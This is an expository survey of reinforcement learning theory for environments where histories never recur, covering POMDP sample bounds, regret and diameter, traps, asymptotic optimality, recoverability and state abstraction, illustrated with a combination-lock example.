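For a fixed γ above 0, Golowich and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time and number of episodes are quasi-polynomial. Both grow roughly like n to the power log n, which is faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. The algorithm builds on the fact that a γ-observable POMDP behaves almost like an MDP with quasi-polynomially many states, because the belief computed from a window of recent actions and observations is, on average, close to the belief computed from the whole history.

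The flickering lock shows why. Once the screen lights up, only the number of presses before that moment matters, and the chance that the screen stays blank for 44 presses in a row is under 1%. The window needed for a given accuracy at any one step therefore doesn't grow with the length of the code. But the presses in a window of 44 can still form 2⁴⁴ different sequences, even ignoring the screen, so a bound based on windows is far larger than this lock requires.

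The algorithm also has to reach all the hidden states without knowing when it has reached them. It looks for a small set of policies whose observation distributions can be combined, with bounded weights, to give any other policy's observation distribution. Under the observability condition, policies that cover the observations in this way cover the hidden states too. Golowich and colleagues add that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, even planning in a known γ-observable POMDP takes quasi-polynomial time.

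Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) prove in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* that polynomially many episodes are enough for "weakly revealing" POMDPs if computation is unlimited. The basic weakly revealing condition differs from γ-observability only in how it measures distance. Their algorithm keeps every model that explains the data nearly as well as the best one does. From these, it picks the model and policy with the highest predicted reward, tries the policy, and discards the models that no longer fit the data well enough. A version of the condition that uses several future observations covers POMDPs with more hidden states than possible observations. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) adapts the combination lock to this setting to determine how the number of episodes needed must depend on the number of possible observations and on how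 weakly they reveal the state.

Jiang and colleagues use a more general count, the Bellman rank M. In their model the agent receives a "context" at each step, which can be the whole history, and their bound does not depend on the number of contexts. The agent starts with N candidate Q-functions. For candidates f and g, it can follow g's preferred actions up to step h, switch to f's, and measure how much f violates the Bellman equation there on average. These averages form one matrix for each step, with a row for each f and a column for each g. M is the largest number of linearly independent columns in any of these matrices.

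In an MDP, each entry is the probability that g leads to a state times f's error in that state, summed over all states. The rank is therefore at most the number of states. In a POMDP whose candidates use only the current observation, the rank is at most the number of hidden states, even if the observations are camera images that never repeat.

The algorithm of Jiang and colleagues follows the candidate that predicts the highest reward. If the reward is as high as predicted, it stops. Otherwise the candidate must violate the Bellman equation at some step, and the algorithm eliminates every candidate with a large error there. Without sampling noise, each elimination adds a column that is independent of the earlier ones, so at most M eliminations can occur per step. With noise, the algorithm needs on the order of M²H³A log(N/δ)/ε² episodes, up to further logarithmic factors.

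The blank-screen lock shows how much this bound depends on what the agent can see. Suppose there is one candidate for each code, and it predicts a reward of 1 as long as the presses so far match that code and 0 otherwise. At the tenth press, the matrix has 512 independent columns, one for each record of nine presses. The Bellman rank is therefore 512 for ten presses and about 6 × 10²⁹ for a hundred. If the agent can see the level, the rank for the 100-press lock is at most 100, and M²H³A is 2 × 10¹⁰, which is still many episodes but far fewer than 10³⁰.

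So the Markov property adds nothing to these guarantees. The bounds differ only through γ, M or a similar number, which describes the environment (for M, together with the candidates). Anyone applying them to a real problem has to argue that this number is favourable. The field has largely accepted this. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that research on partial observability has concentrated on structured subclasses, because learning without structural assumptions requires exponential resources.

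Some of the newest results give the agent access to hidden parts of the state. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025), the agent can choose to measure the hidden part. If rewards depend only on the observed part, every such problem is weakly revealing over two steps, and polynomially many episodes suffice for learning. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reviews work on training with the hidden states visible, as in a simulator. This access makes learning statistically tractable even for general POMDPs.

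Seeing part of the hidden state is not enough for efficient learning in general. In *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information*, Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) let the agent look up some components of the hidden state at every step, but never all of them at once. They construct cases in which one action sequence has a slightly higher reward than the rest, and nothing the agent sees before the final reward helps identify it, even if the agent looks up different components in turn. Any algorithm then needs on the order of Aᴴ⁻¹/ε² episodes. They obtain efficient learning in two restricted settings, one where the agent also gets noisy signals about the components it did not look up, and one where the components change independently and the agent limits how it adapts its queries.

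### Convergence without returning to any history

A learning process can also converge without repeating a history, if something else takes the place of repetition. In *Closed-Loop Generative Selection*, Fackeldey and Schütte (2026) analyse a drug discovery method in which a generative model proposes M candidate molecules, a test scores them, and the best N of the old and new molecules form the next pool. The model then retrains on the pools so far and proposes again. The sequence of pools is generally not Markov, because the next proposals depend on how earlier pools trained the model. Fackeldey and Schütte therefore take the full list of pools as the state, which makes the process Markov under any retraining rule.

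Convergence comes from two other assumptions. The selection step never discards the best molecule found so far, and the model gives every possible molecule at least a fixed probability α in every proposal, whatever the history. Each round of M proposals then finds a target molecule with probability at least β = 1 − (1 − α)ᴹ, so the chance of finding none in T rounds is at most (1 − β)ᵀ. No history has to recur, because the model can propose the same target after any history. An environment where a mistake can make the target permanently unreachable would violate the second assumption.

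Fackeldey and Schütte acknowledge that the resulting bound on the expected number of rounds, 1/β, can be astronomically large. The probabilities of all molecules add up to 1, so with 10¹² possible molecules, α is at most 10⁻¹². At 1,000 proposals a round, the bound is at least about a billion rounds, or 10¹² proposals, which is the average number needed to find one particular molecule by drawing at random. Convergence is still guaranteed, but the bound on its speed doesn't take into account anything the trained model has learned.

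Fackeldey and Schütte's sharper bound adds up the expected time at each level of the best score so far. It depends on how likely the model is to propose something better than the current best, so using it requires knowing how well the model learns. They tested this on 40-bit strings scored by the number of ones. Uniform random proposals stalled at about 30 and never reached 40 within the budget, while every version that learned reached 40 in all runs. The version that trained only on the latest pool took 9.3 rounds on average, compared with 69.2 for the one that trained on the whole history.

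## Regret guarantees and mistakes that cannot be undone

A bound on the number of episodes ignores how much reward an agent loses while it learns. Regret measures this loss. Let ρ* be the highest average reward per step that any policy can achieve in the long run. If an agent receives rewards r₁, …, r_T in its first T steps, its regret is

T ρ* − (r₁ + … + r_T)

The definition involves no restarts, so the agent must continue from wherever its mistakes leave it. If regret grows more slowly than T (sublinear regret), the agent's average reward approaches the best possible. If rewards are never negative, regret cannot exceed T ρ*, which is the trivial bound.

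### Why regret bounds depend on the diameter

Suppose the ten-press lock shows its level, gives a reward of 1 each time it opens, then drops back to level 0 and keeps accepting presses. An agent that knows the code opens it every ten presses, so ρ* = 1/10. An agent that doesn't know the code can try left at each new level and switch to right there if left was wrong. It makes at most one mistake per level, and a mistake at level k wastes k + 1 presses, so it wastes at most 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 presses. However long it runs, it opens the lock at most six fewer times than the agent that knows the code.

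Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound for every finite MDP in which each state is reachable from every other. Their algorithm, UCRL2, considers all the MDPs that are plausible given its experience, picks the one with the highest achievable average reward, and follows the best policy for it. It picks again when the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret after T steps is at most a constant times

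D S √(A T log(T/δ))

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. D is the diameter, the average number of steps that the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for whichever pair of states takes longest. The lock's diameter is 9, because getting from level 0 to level 9 takes nine correct presses and no other journey takes longer.

A conference version of the same paper, by Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, explains why the diameter appears in the bound. Over any fixed number of steps, starting in one state can yield at most D more reward than starting in another, because an agent in the worse state could reach the better one in D steps on average and miss at most D in reward. An error in the estimated transition probabilities therefore reduces reward by at most about D times its size per step. These errors shrink as the agent returns to the same states and repeats the same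 actions, which is why the bound grows roughly like √T. The paper also constructs MDPs in which every algorithm has regret of order √(DSAT) or more, so no analysis could remove D altogether.

The bound is loose. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives it with a constant of 34, so at δ = 0.05 the bound for the lock falls below the trivial bound of T/10 only after about 50 billion presses. The bound on loss per press keeps shrinking towards 0 after that.

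When the states are histories, no policy leads from a history back to an earlier one, so the diameter is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. Yet the lock is the same, and although a mistake stays in the history, it sets the agent back by at most ten presses.

Some later bounds replace the diameter with the bias span, which is the largest long-run advantage in total reward that one starting state can have over another under an optimal policy. The lock's span is 0.9, because an agent at level 9 is nine presses, or 0.9 openings, ahead of an agent at level 0. The span is the same if histories are the states. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives an example with an infinite diameter and a span of 1/2. It also shows that an agent that doesn't know the span in advance has to keep testing an action that has never led anywhere, because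 the action might still have a tiny chance of leading to a region with twice the reward. The agent's regret therefore cannot be logarithmic in T.

These bounds depend on the number of states even when the span replaces D. In the proof for UCRL2, the estimation errors over T steps add up in proportion to the sum of √N over all state-action pairs, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the pair. The lock has 20 pairs when levels are the states, so the sum is at most √(20T). If histories are the states and every step produces a new one, each N is 1 and the sum is T, which makes the bound trivial whatever replaces D. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* avoids the problem by giving the agent several feature maps, one of which turns histories into the states of a small MDP. The bound then depends on that MDP's diameter and number of states.

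### Locks that jam

Now suppose that a wrong press jams the lock for good. The diameter is infinite even when levels are the states, because nothing leads out of the jammed state. If all codes are equally likely, any agent has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of jamming the lock before opening it. Once the lock is jammed, the agent's regret grows by 1/10 with every press. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) notes that traps like this make worst-case regret linear in general classes of environments.

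Much of the field excludes traps by assuming ergodicity. A mild version requires that some policy visit every state infinitely often. No policy can do this in a history MDP, so the assumption fails for both locks. Neither ergodicity nor the diameter can therefore distinguish a lock on which a mistake loses ten presses from one on which it loses all future reward. General reinforcement learning, which studies environments that may depend on the whole history, instead uses conditions on the reward the agent can still get.

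### Policies that succeed throughout a class

*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) considers a Bayesian agent that knows only that its environment belongs to a certain class. The agent assigns each environment in the class a prior probability and follows the policy with the highest average reward, weighted by these probabilities. A policy is self-optimising if its average reward approaches the best possible in every environment of the class. Hutter proves that if any self-optimising policy exists, the agent's policy is self-optimising too.

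The proof defines a policy's loss in an environment as how much less reward it earns there than the best policy for that environment. The Bayesian policy has the smallest weighted average loss of all policies, so its average is no larger than that of the self-optimising policy. Since no loss is negative, the Bayesian policy's loss in the true environment μ is at most its weighted average loss divided by w(μ). For example, on each of the 1,024 locks that show their level and drop back to level 0 after a mistake, the left-first strategy loses at most six openings. A Bayesian agent with equal weights therefore loses at most 6 × 1,024 = 6,144 openings on the true lock, however long the run it plans for.

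This argument does not require any history to recur. It requires one policy that succeeds in every environment of the class, which no policy can do if the class contains two jamming locks with different first buttons. Hutter shows that such a policy exists for ergodic MDPs. An agent with m steps can act at random for about m^(2/3) of them and then follow the best policy for the probabilities it has estimated. Its average loss shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/3). Single observations recur here, and each serves as the state of the MDP.

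### Asymptotic optimality

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses a weaker benchmark to cover much larger classes of environments, such as all computable ones (those a computer program could simulate). It compares the value of the agent's policy with the optimal value, both measured from each history the agent reaches. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap goes to 0 in every environment of the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time goes to 0 in every such environment.

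Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, under any computable discounting. Their argument compares two environments. In the first, "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays nothing, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop taking long runs of "down". The second is identical up to that point, but a long enough run of "down" from then on makes every later "down" pay 1. A deterministic agent never takes that run, so it never discovers the reward.

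Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) solve the problem in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* with a policy that explores at random. The agent is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and the probability of exploring falls to 0 because there is only a finite amount to learn. The policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, provided the agent doesn't become ever more farsighted. They have in mind tasks such as conversation, in which a chatbot never returns to the same state.

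These guarantees don't need recurrence, because they compare the agent with the best policy from its current situation. For the same reason, they ignore damage already done. Once a lock is jammed, every policy earns 0, so an agent that jams it counts as optimal from then on. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent would count as optimal even if it had deliberately entered an inescapable "hell", and suspect that this is unavoidable for learning algorithms in non-ergodic environments.

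Asymptotic optimality can even lead an agent into traps. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) assumes an environment in which no course of action brings near-maximal reward for ever. It proves that for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event either happens or becomes permanently impossible. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent is either destroyed or ends up in a position where it can't be. If the agent stopped trying something, it would fail to be optimal in an environment that looks the same so far but gives maximal reward for ever after one more try. AIXI, Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent, is not asymptotically optimal because it may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, but Cohen and colleagues find its behaviour reasonable.

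### Recoverability

To get from asymptotic optimality back to regret, Leike and colleagues add a condition called recoverability. Let an agent follow any policy, however bad, for the first t − 1 steps, and take the expected optimal value from the history it has reached. Compare this with the expected optimal value after following the optimal policy for those steps. The environment is recoverable if the largest possible gap goes to 0 as t grows. (Values are rescaled here to lie between 0 and 1.)

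Leike and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on discounting, a policy has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment if it is asymptotically optimal, meaning that its expected gap from the optimal value goes to 0. Asymptotic optimality ensures that the agent eventually does about as well as it can from its current position, and recoverability ensures that this position is about as good as any it could have reached. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in this sense. The agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again.

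Recoverability compares the values of histories, so no history has to recur, and the answer is the same whether the states are levels or histories. The jamming lock isn't recoverable. For the lock that drops back to level 0, the result depends on the discounting. With γ = 0.9, the rescaled optimal value is about 0.15 at level 9 and 0.06 at level 0. This gap returns every ten presses forever, so this lock isn't recoverable either, even though mistakes on it do little harm. Leike and colleagues warn that ordinary discounting makes the condition very strong, because the agent never looks further ahead than it did at the start.

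They suggest a discount weight of e^(−√t)/√t at step t, which makes the agent look gradually further ahead. After a million steps, about the next 9,200 steps carry 99% of the remaining weight. Ten lost presses hardly matter over that many steps, and they matter less as time goes on, so the lock is recoverable. However, the theorem gives no rate, so nobody can use it to calculate how long the agent will take to reach a given average reward.

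### A kind of optimality that every policy has

Hutter's 2002 paper also proves that the Bayesian policy is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. In a small class, Pareto optimality rules out some bad policies. For example, on the 1,024 blank-screen locks that reset after every ten presses, an agent that enters the same code in every episode is not Pareto optimal. An agent that tried that code first and moved on if it failed would do as well on one lock and better on the other 1,023.

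Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose that a policy π′ did at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions at some history that both can reach. Some environment reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is π's and 0 forever otherwise. π does better than π′ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

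Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments". The agent that always enters the same code also has buddy environments, which give no reward after the first change of code. Restricting the class to finite POMDPs would not help, because a buddy environment needs only finitely many hidden states.

### The exchange between Cohen and Kosoy

Participants in the forum discussion *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?* disputed whether regret is a realistic standard. Michael Cohen, who wrote the opening post, argued that an AGI could have a regret bound only if it asked an optimal teacher about every action, which would make it useless. He said that no actions are recoverable in the real world, so nobody can be sure that an agent is acting optimally when it chooses for itself.

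Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, replied that a "subjective" regret bound, which averages over a prior on environments, needs only some actions to be approximately recoverable, as some are in the real world. Kosoy added that a rational treatment of irrecoverable actions should still lead to mathematical conditions, some of which might resemble regret bounds, and that finite MDPs are a natural place to start. Kosoy also considered good regret bounds when all actions are recoverable to be a necessary but not sufficient sanity test for an algorithm.

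Cohen's claim is true of histories, but Leike and colleagues define recoverability in terms of value, and by that standard many mistakes are recoverable. A traveller who misses a train can't undo the mistake, but it rarely affects what the traveller can do a year later. Where there are real traps, Cohen is right that no agent can be sure of sublinear regret without further assumptions or help.

A subjective bound also depends on the prior. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior that puts most of its weight on an environment that gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates from a chosen policy. The chosen policy has almost no regret when averaged over this prior, however badly it performs in the true environment.

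The agent may not need to ask a mentor about every action. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), theoretical work on irreversible costs is still limited, and asking for help is the most common approach. The 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues presents Mentee, an agent that leaves all exploration to a mentor. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to 0. The paper also describes Kosoy's result for finite MDPs, in which regret stays finite because the agent takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor do so. Cohen and colleagues can't use this rule because their environments need not have finitely many states.

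*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that regret and the number of requests for help can both be sublinear in MDPs with irreversible dynamics and infinitely many states. The agent applies what it has learned in one state to similar states. Using this approach in a history MDP would require specifying which histories are similar.

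### Judging an agent by the situations it meets

Bowling and Elelimy would give up the standard benchmark altogether. They study continual reinforcement learning, in which an agent should never stop learning. They argue that the MDP formalism both supports and is supported by three other habits of the field: looking for a fixed optimal policy, scoring agents by expected total reward, and testing them in environments that restart. A fixed optimal policy would end learning, and nobody can estimate an expected total from a run that happens only once.

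In this alternative, the environment is a history process, which contains the same information as a history MDP and adds no assumptions about recurrence or structure. The agent sorts histories into its own finite set of states, and a learning rule picks a policy over those states at every step.

To judge the agent, they consider deviations, which are systematic changes to the policies that the learning rule picks. "Always use policy π instead" is one example. The agent's regret for not having made a deviation φ is

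(1/T) Σₜ (E[return from hₜ with φ] − E[return from hₜ without φ])

where hₜ is the history the agent actually reached at step t, and each return is the discounted reward over a fixed number of further steps. The agent is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if this regret goes to 0 for each of them. The average is over T different situations, so the agent never has to meet the same one twice.

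Bowling and Elelimy answer three objections to the measure. The first is that nobody observes what a deviation would have earned. They reply that one can estimate it by reweighting the actual rewards, as long as the agent's choices are random enough. The second is that a deviation made from the beginning would have led to other histories. They reply that they want to judge the agent only on the situations it faced. They accept the third objection, that the measure can't rank two agents because each faces different situations.

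This limitation is serious when mistakes are permanent. An agent that jams the lock with its first press has no regret from then on, because no deviation could earn anything, so its average regret goes to 0. But an agent has regret forever if it opens the lock every twelve presses when it could learn to do so every ten. Hindsight rationality therefore has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality.

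*Position*, the 2026 paper in favour of learning after deployment, adopts the history process and applies it to commercial systems such as Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers update it from users' reactions every one and a half to two hours, which led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. The training objective is the average reward for a single suggestion, so the system can learn from millions of separate requests. A bad suggestion usually wastes only a moment of a programmer's time.

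The effects of mistakes can last longer in another of the paper's examples, Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders, because each match changes where drivers will be next. Lyft ran extensive experiments before the global launch, and the system's developers said that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

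## When different histories can be grouped into one state

A feature map φ that groups histories may turn their endlessly growing tree into a few states that the agent visits repeatedly. Guarantees that need recurring states can then apply. But an agent that sees only the group can't treat the histories in it differently, so the grouping must preserve any distinction the agent needs to choose well.

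### From the same predictions to the same best action

After history h and action a, the probability of reaching state s′ with reward r is

P_φ(s′, r | h, a) = Σ P(o, r | h, a),

where the sum runs over the observations o that lead to s′, meaning that φ(h a o r) = s′. The strictest condition on φ is the one that makes the grouped process an MDP: this probability must be the same for every history in a group. Computer scientists call the condition bisimulation, and in the theory of Markov chains its name is lumpability. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a room with dirty dishes. A bisimulation can ignore the wallpaper and keep only where the dishes are and how dirty they are.

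Under this condition, solving the small MDP also solves the original problem. Hutter proves that each state has the same optimal Q-values as every history grouped into it, and that the two problems have the same optimal policies.

However, the condition also requires the state to predict things that may not affect the reward. Majeed and Hutter (2020) point out in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* that a Markov state built from camera images has to predict the next image, so a sharper camera requires more states even if the extra detail is useless.

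Li, Walsh and Littman set out five conditions in 2006, from strict to loose. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers, summarises the results for planning and learning. The table adds the number of states each condition allows for one episode of the ten-press lock, with γ = 0.9 and a code that uses both buttons.

| What histories in a group share | States for the lock | Planning with the groups | Q-learning with the groups |
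|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the next reward and group | 19 | Optimal | Converges, optimal policy |
| Q-values under every policy | 11 | Optimal | Converges, optimal policy |
| Optimal Q-values of all actions | 11 | Optimal | Converges, optimal policy |
| An optimal action and its value | 11 | Optimal | Optimal policy, but the values may not settle unless the agent's behaviour is fixed |
| An optimal action | 2 | Can be suboptimal | Can converge to a suboptimal policy |

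Bisimulation needs 19 states because it tracks how many presses remain even after a mistake has made them pointless. All histories with a mistake have Q-values of 0, so the next three conditions group them into one state. The ten histories without a mistake stay separate because discounting gives each a different value. The last condition needs only one state for "press left" and one for "press right".

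Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world that separates the middle three conditions, which the lock doesn't. Its state consists of a position (X and Y), plus a colour and a counter with d possible values each. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and is never worth taking. A grouping by all the optimal Q-values must still keep the colour, because this action's Q-value depends on it. A grouping by the optimal action and its value keeps only X and Y, so the number of states no longer grows with d. A grouping by the optimal action alone keeps only X, and planning with it gives a suboptimal policy.

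The three-press lock with the code left, right, right shows what can go wrong under the loosest condition. After any mistake both buttons are equally good, so we can put all the histories with a mistake in the "press right" group. The "press left" group then contains only the empty history. In a model whose only states are these two groups, pressing either button first leads to the "press right" group with no reward. Planning with this model therefore gives no reason to start with left, even though the lock opens only if the first press is left.

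### Averaging over the histories in a group

If a grouping isn't a bisimulation, its transition probabilities depend on which of the grouped histories the agent has had. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) give a small example in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. Actions a and b lead from a starting state to two different states, which the feature map treats as one. If the agent then takes a, its reward is 0 if its first action was a and 1 if it was b, so the grouped state has no single reward for a. Averaging over the two underlying states gives an MDP, but the predicted reward can then be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the weights.

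Hutter does the same for histories. For each state s and action a, choose weights B(h | s, a) that are never negative, are 0 for histories outside s and add up to 1. Then define

p(s′, r | s, a) = Σₕ B(h | s, a) P_φ(s′, r | h, a).

The sum includes histories of every length, so p does not change with time even if the environment does. It therefore defines a stationary MDP for every environment, feature map and choice of weights. This MDP generally doesn't describe how the groups actually follow one another, because the real sequence may depend on the whole past. It is meant to give the agent an ordinary MDP to solve, so that the agent can use the resulting optimal policy in the real environment.

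Hutter's first example shows why this can work. The environment is a Markov process with four observations, 00, 01, 10 and 11, in which actions have no effect. The feature map keeps only the second digit, so 00 and 10 form state 0, while 01 and 11 form state 1. The process always moves to state 1 from 10 but only half the time from 00, so the grouped process is far from Markov.

But the two observations in each state have the same value. With γ = 0.9, that value is about 4.74 in state 0 and 5.26 in state 1. Observation 10 gives no immediate reward and always leads to state 1, so its value is 0.9 × 5.26 ≈ 4.74. Observation 00 gives an immediate reward of 0.24 and the next value averages 5, so its value is 0.24 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.74. If the averaged MDP puts weight w on 00 and 1 − w on 10, its predicted reward and its chance of staying in state 0 both depend on w. Raising w increases the reward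 and lowers the discounted next value by the same amount, so the averaged MDP gives the correct values for every w.

### How much reward the averaged model can lose

Exact matches are rare. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact conditions offer nothing to group in an environment where no two situations are exactly alike. Hutter's main theorem therefore allows small differences. Suppose that, for every action, the optimal Q-values of any two histories in the same group differ by at most ε. If the agent follows the optimal policy of the averaged MDP, then after any history it loses at most

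2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the optimal value. The theorem holds for any environment and any weights, and nothing in it requires the grouped process to be even approximately Markov.

The proof uses the same kind of contraction as the proof that optimal values are unique. Let q(s, a) be the optimal Q-value in the averaged MDP, and let δ be the largest gap between q(s, a) and Q(h, a) over all actions and all histories h in s. Then the values of the best actions, v(s) and V(h), also differ by at most δ.

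By the Bellman equation, q(s, a) is the average of r + γ v(s′) in the averaged MDP. If we write down the Bellman equation for each history in the group and average these equations with the weights B, we get the same expression with V(h′) in place of v(s′). So q(s, a) is within γδ of the weighted average of the histories' Q-values. All the Q-values in that average are within ε of one another, so the average is within ε of each of them. Together these steps give

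δ ≤ γδ + ε, and hence δ ≤ ε / (1 − γ).

Only the second ε-step involves the feature map, and its sole requirement is that Q-values within a group be close. Two histories in the same group can lead to completely different situations, as long as the immediate reward plus the reward the agent can obtain afterward is about the same.

The error in q is at most ε/(1 − γ) both for the action that looks best in the averaged MDP and for the action that is actually best, so choosing the wrong one loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, so the policy's total discounted loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

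With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, grouping histories whose Q-values agree to within 0.01 may reduce the return by up to 2, out of a maximum of 10. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires agreement to within 0.0005. With γ = 0.99, agreement to within 0.01 gives a bound of 200 on the loss. The return can't exceed 100, so this bound guarantees nothing, even though the Q-values agree to within a ten-thousandth of the largest possible return.

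### When the averaged model has the wrong best action

Hutter also shows that the averaged MDP can be misleading if histories in a group share an optimal action but not its value. This example has two observations, 0 and 1, and two actions, α and β, with γ = 0, so only the next reward counts.

| Action | Reward at 0 | Reward at 1 | Next observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1/6 | 1 | Always 0 |
| β | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

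α gives a higher reward at both observations, so it is always the right choice. Now put both observations in one state, and weight them by how often they occur when the agent keeps taking the action in question. With α, the agent is always at 0 after the first step and earns 1/6. With β, it spends half its time at each observation and earns 1/4 on average. The best action in the averaged MDP is therefore β, which is worse at both observations.

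The problem here comes from the weights, which put all of α's weight on the observation where every action earns little. If both actions had equal weights on the two observations, α would score 7/12 and β would still score 1/4. But choosing better weights doesn't always help, because no weights make the two-group model of the three-press lock favour the right first press. Hutter adds that the example with α and β works only for γ below 2/5, but that there are others for every discount factor below 1.

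The weights also matter in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which relaxes bisimulation by weighting errors in the predicted rewards and transitions by how often a chosen policy visits each state. This gives much smaller models. In one of the paper's examples, however, the whole task collapses into a single state under one policy but would not under a policy that always moves left. A model that is accurate in the states one policy visits may not reliably predict whether another policy would do better.

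Hutter proves that the averaged MDP's optimal policy is also optimal in the original process if histories in a group share both an optimal action and its exact value. Near-equal Q-values are also enough, but Hutter leaves open whether a shared optimal action with near-equal optimal values is. The difficulty is that the chosen action could be very bad at a few unlikely histories without much effect on the averaged values.

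### A number of states that is enough for every environment

The theorem about Q-values leads to a surprising bound. Rewards between 0 and 1 give Q-values between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Round every optimal Q-value down to a multiple of ε, and put two histories in the same state if their rounded Q-values agree for every action. There are about 1/(ε(1 − γ)) possible rounded values for each action, so the number of states is about that number to the power |A|, where |A| is the number of actions. To guarantee a loss of at most ε′, set ε = ε′(1 − γ)²/2. Hutter concludes that the number of states required is at most

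(3 / (ε′(1 − γ)³))^|A|.

The number of actions is the only property of the environment in the formula, so the bound does not depend on the number of possible observations or on whether the environment changes over time. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and a permitted loss of 0.1, the bound is 30,000² = 900 million states. A history tree with two actions and two observations exceeds this fixed bound after 15 steps and keeps growing.

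The number of states given by this formula grows exponentially with the number of actions, exceeding 10⁷¹ for 16 actions. Majeed and Hutter avoid this by letting the agent choose its action in stages. For example, an agent with 16 actions can make four choices between two options. After each of the first three choices, the environment repeats the last observation and gives no reward. After the fourth, it responds as it would have to the complete action. The discount factor for each choice is γ^(1/4), so four choices discount the future as much as one action did before.

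Majeed and Hutter prove that a near-optimal policy for this modified problem yields a near-optimal policy for the original one. Histories get longer, but that has no effect on a bound that doesn't depend on their number. Every choice is now between two options, so the exponent falls to 2, and the number of states is at most

4 ⌈1 − γ + log₂|A|⌉⁶ / (γ² ε′² (1 − γ)⁶),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The table compares the bounds for γ = 0.9 and ε′ = 0.1. The middle column uses Majeed and Hutter's slightly improved version of the original formula, with 2 in place of 3.

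| Actions | One choice per action | Choices between two options |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 16 | 7 × 10⁶⁸ | 8 × 10¹² |
| 1,024 | about 10⁴⁴⁰⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁴ |

Majeed and Hutter acknowledge that any reasonable γ and ε′ still give a huge number of states. If near-equal values and a shared optimal action turned out to be enough to group histories, Hutter's original approach would need a number of states only proportional to the number of actions, without staged choices.

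### Why the bound doesn't help to find the states

A small set of states always exists in a trivial sense. For any environment, let φ(h) be an optimal action after history h. There are then no more states than actions, and taking action φ(h) after each history h is optimal. Hutter's theorem is stronger because it guarantees that the agent can find a good policy by planning in the averaged MDP. But its feature map also comes from the optimal Q-values, and an agent that knew those would already know which actions are optimal. Hutter raises this objection and asks whether the result is more than a curiosity.

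The blank-screen lock shows how serious the objection is. Three states are enough for a code of any length: "no mistake so far and left is next", "no mistake so far and right is next", and "mistake". The grouped process isn't Markov, because the state doesn't show whether the next correct press will open the lock. Yet in the averaged MDP a reward remains possible only after a correct press, so the optimal policy presses the correct buttons, provided that every history has some weight in the average. This reduces the 100-press lock from about 10³⁰ histories to three states. But each code has a different feature map, so finding the correct map is as hard as finding the code.

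Another of Hutter's constructions renames the actions after each history so that the optimal action always has the same name. On the lock, the buttons become "correct" and "wrong" instead of "left" and "right". All histories then share an optimal action, so requiring this of histories in the same state no longer restricts the grouping. Hutter notes that this is useful in practice only if the agent can learn the renaming without already knowing the policy.

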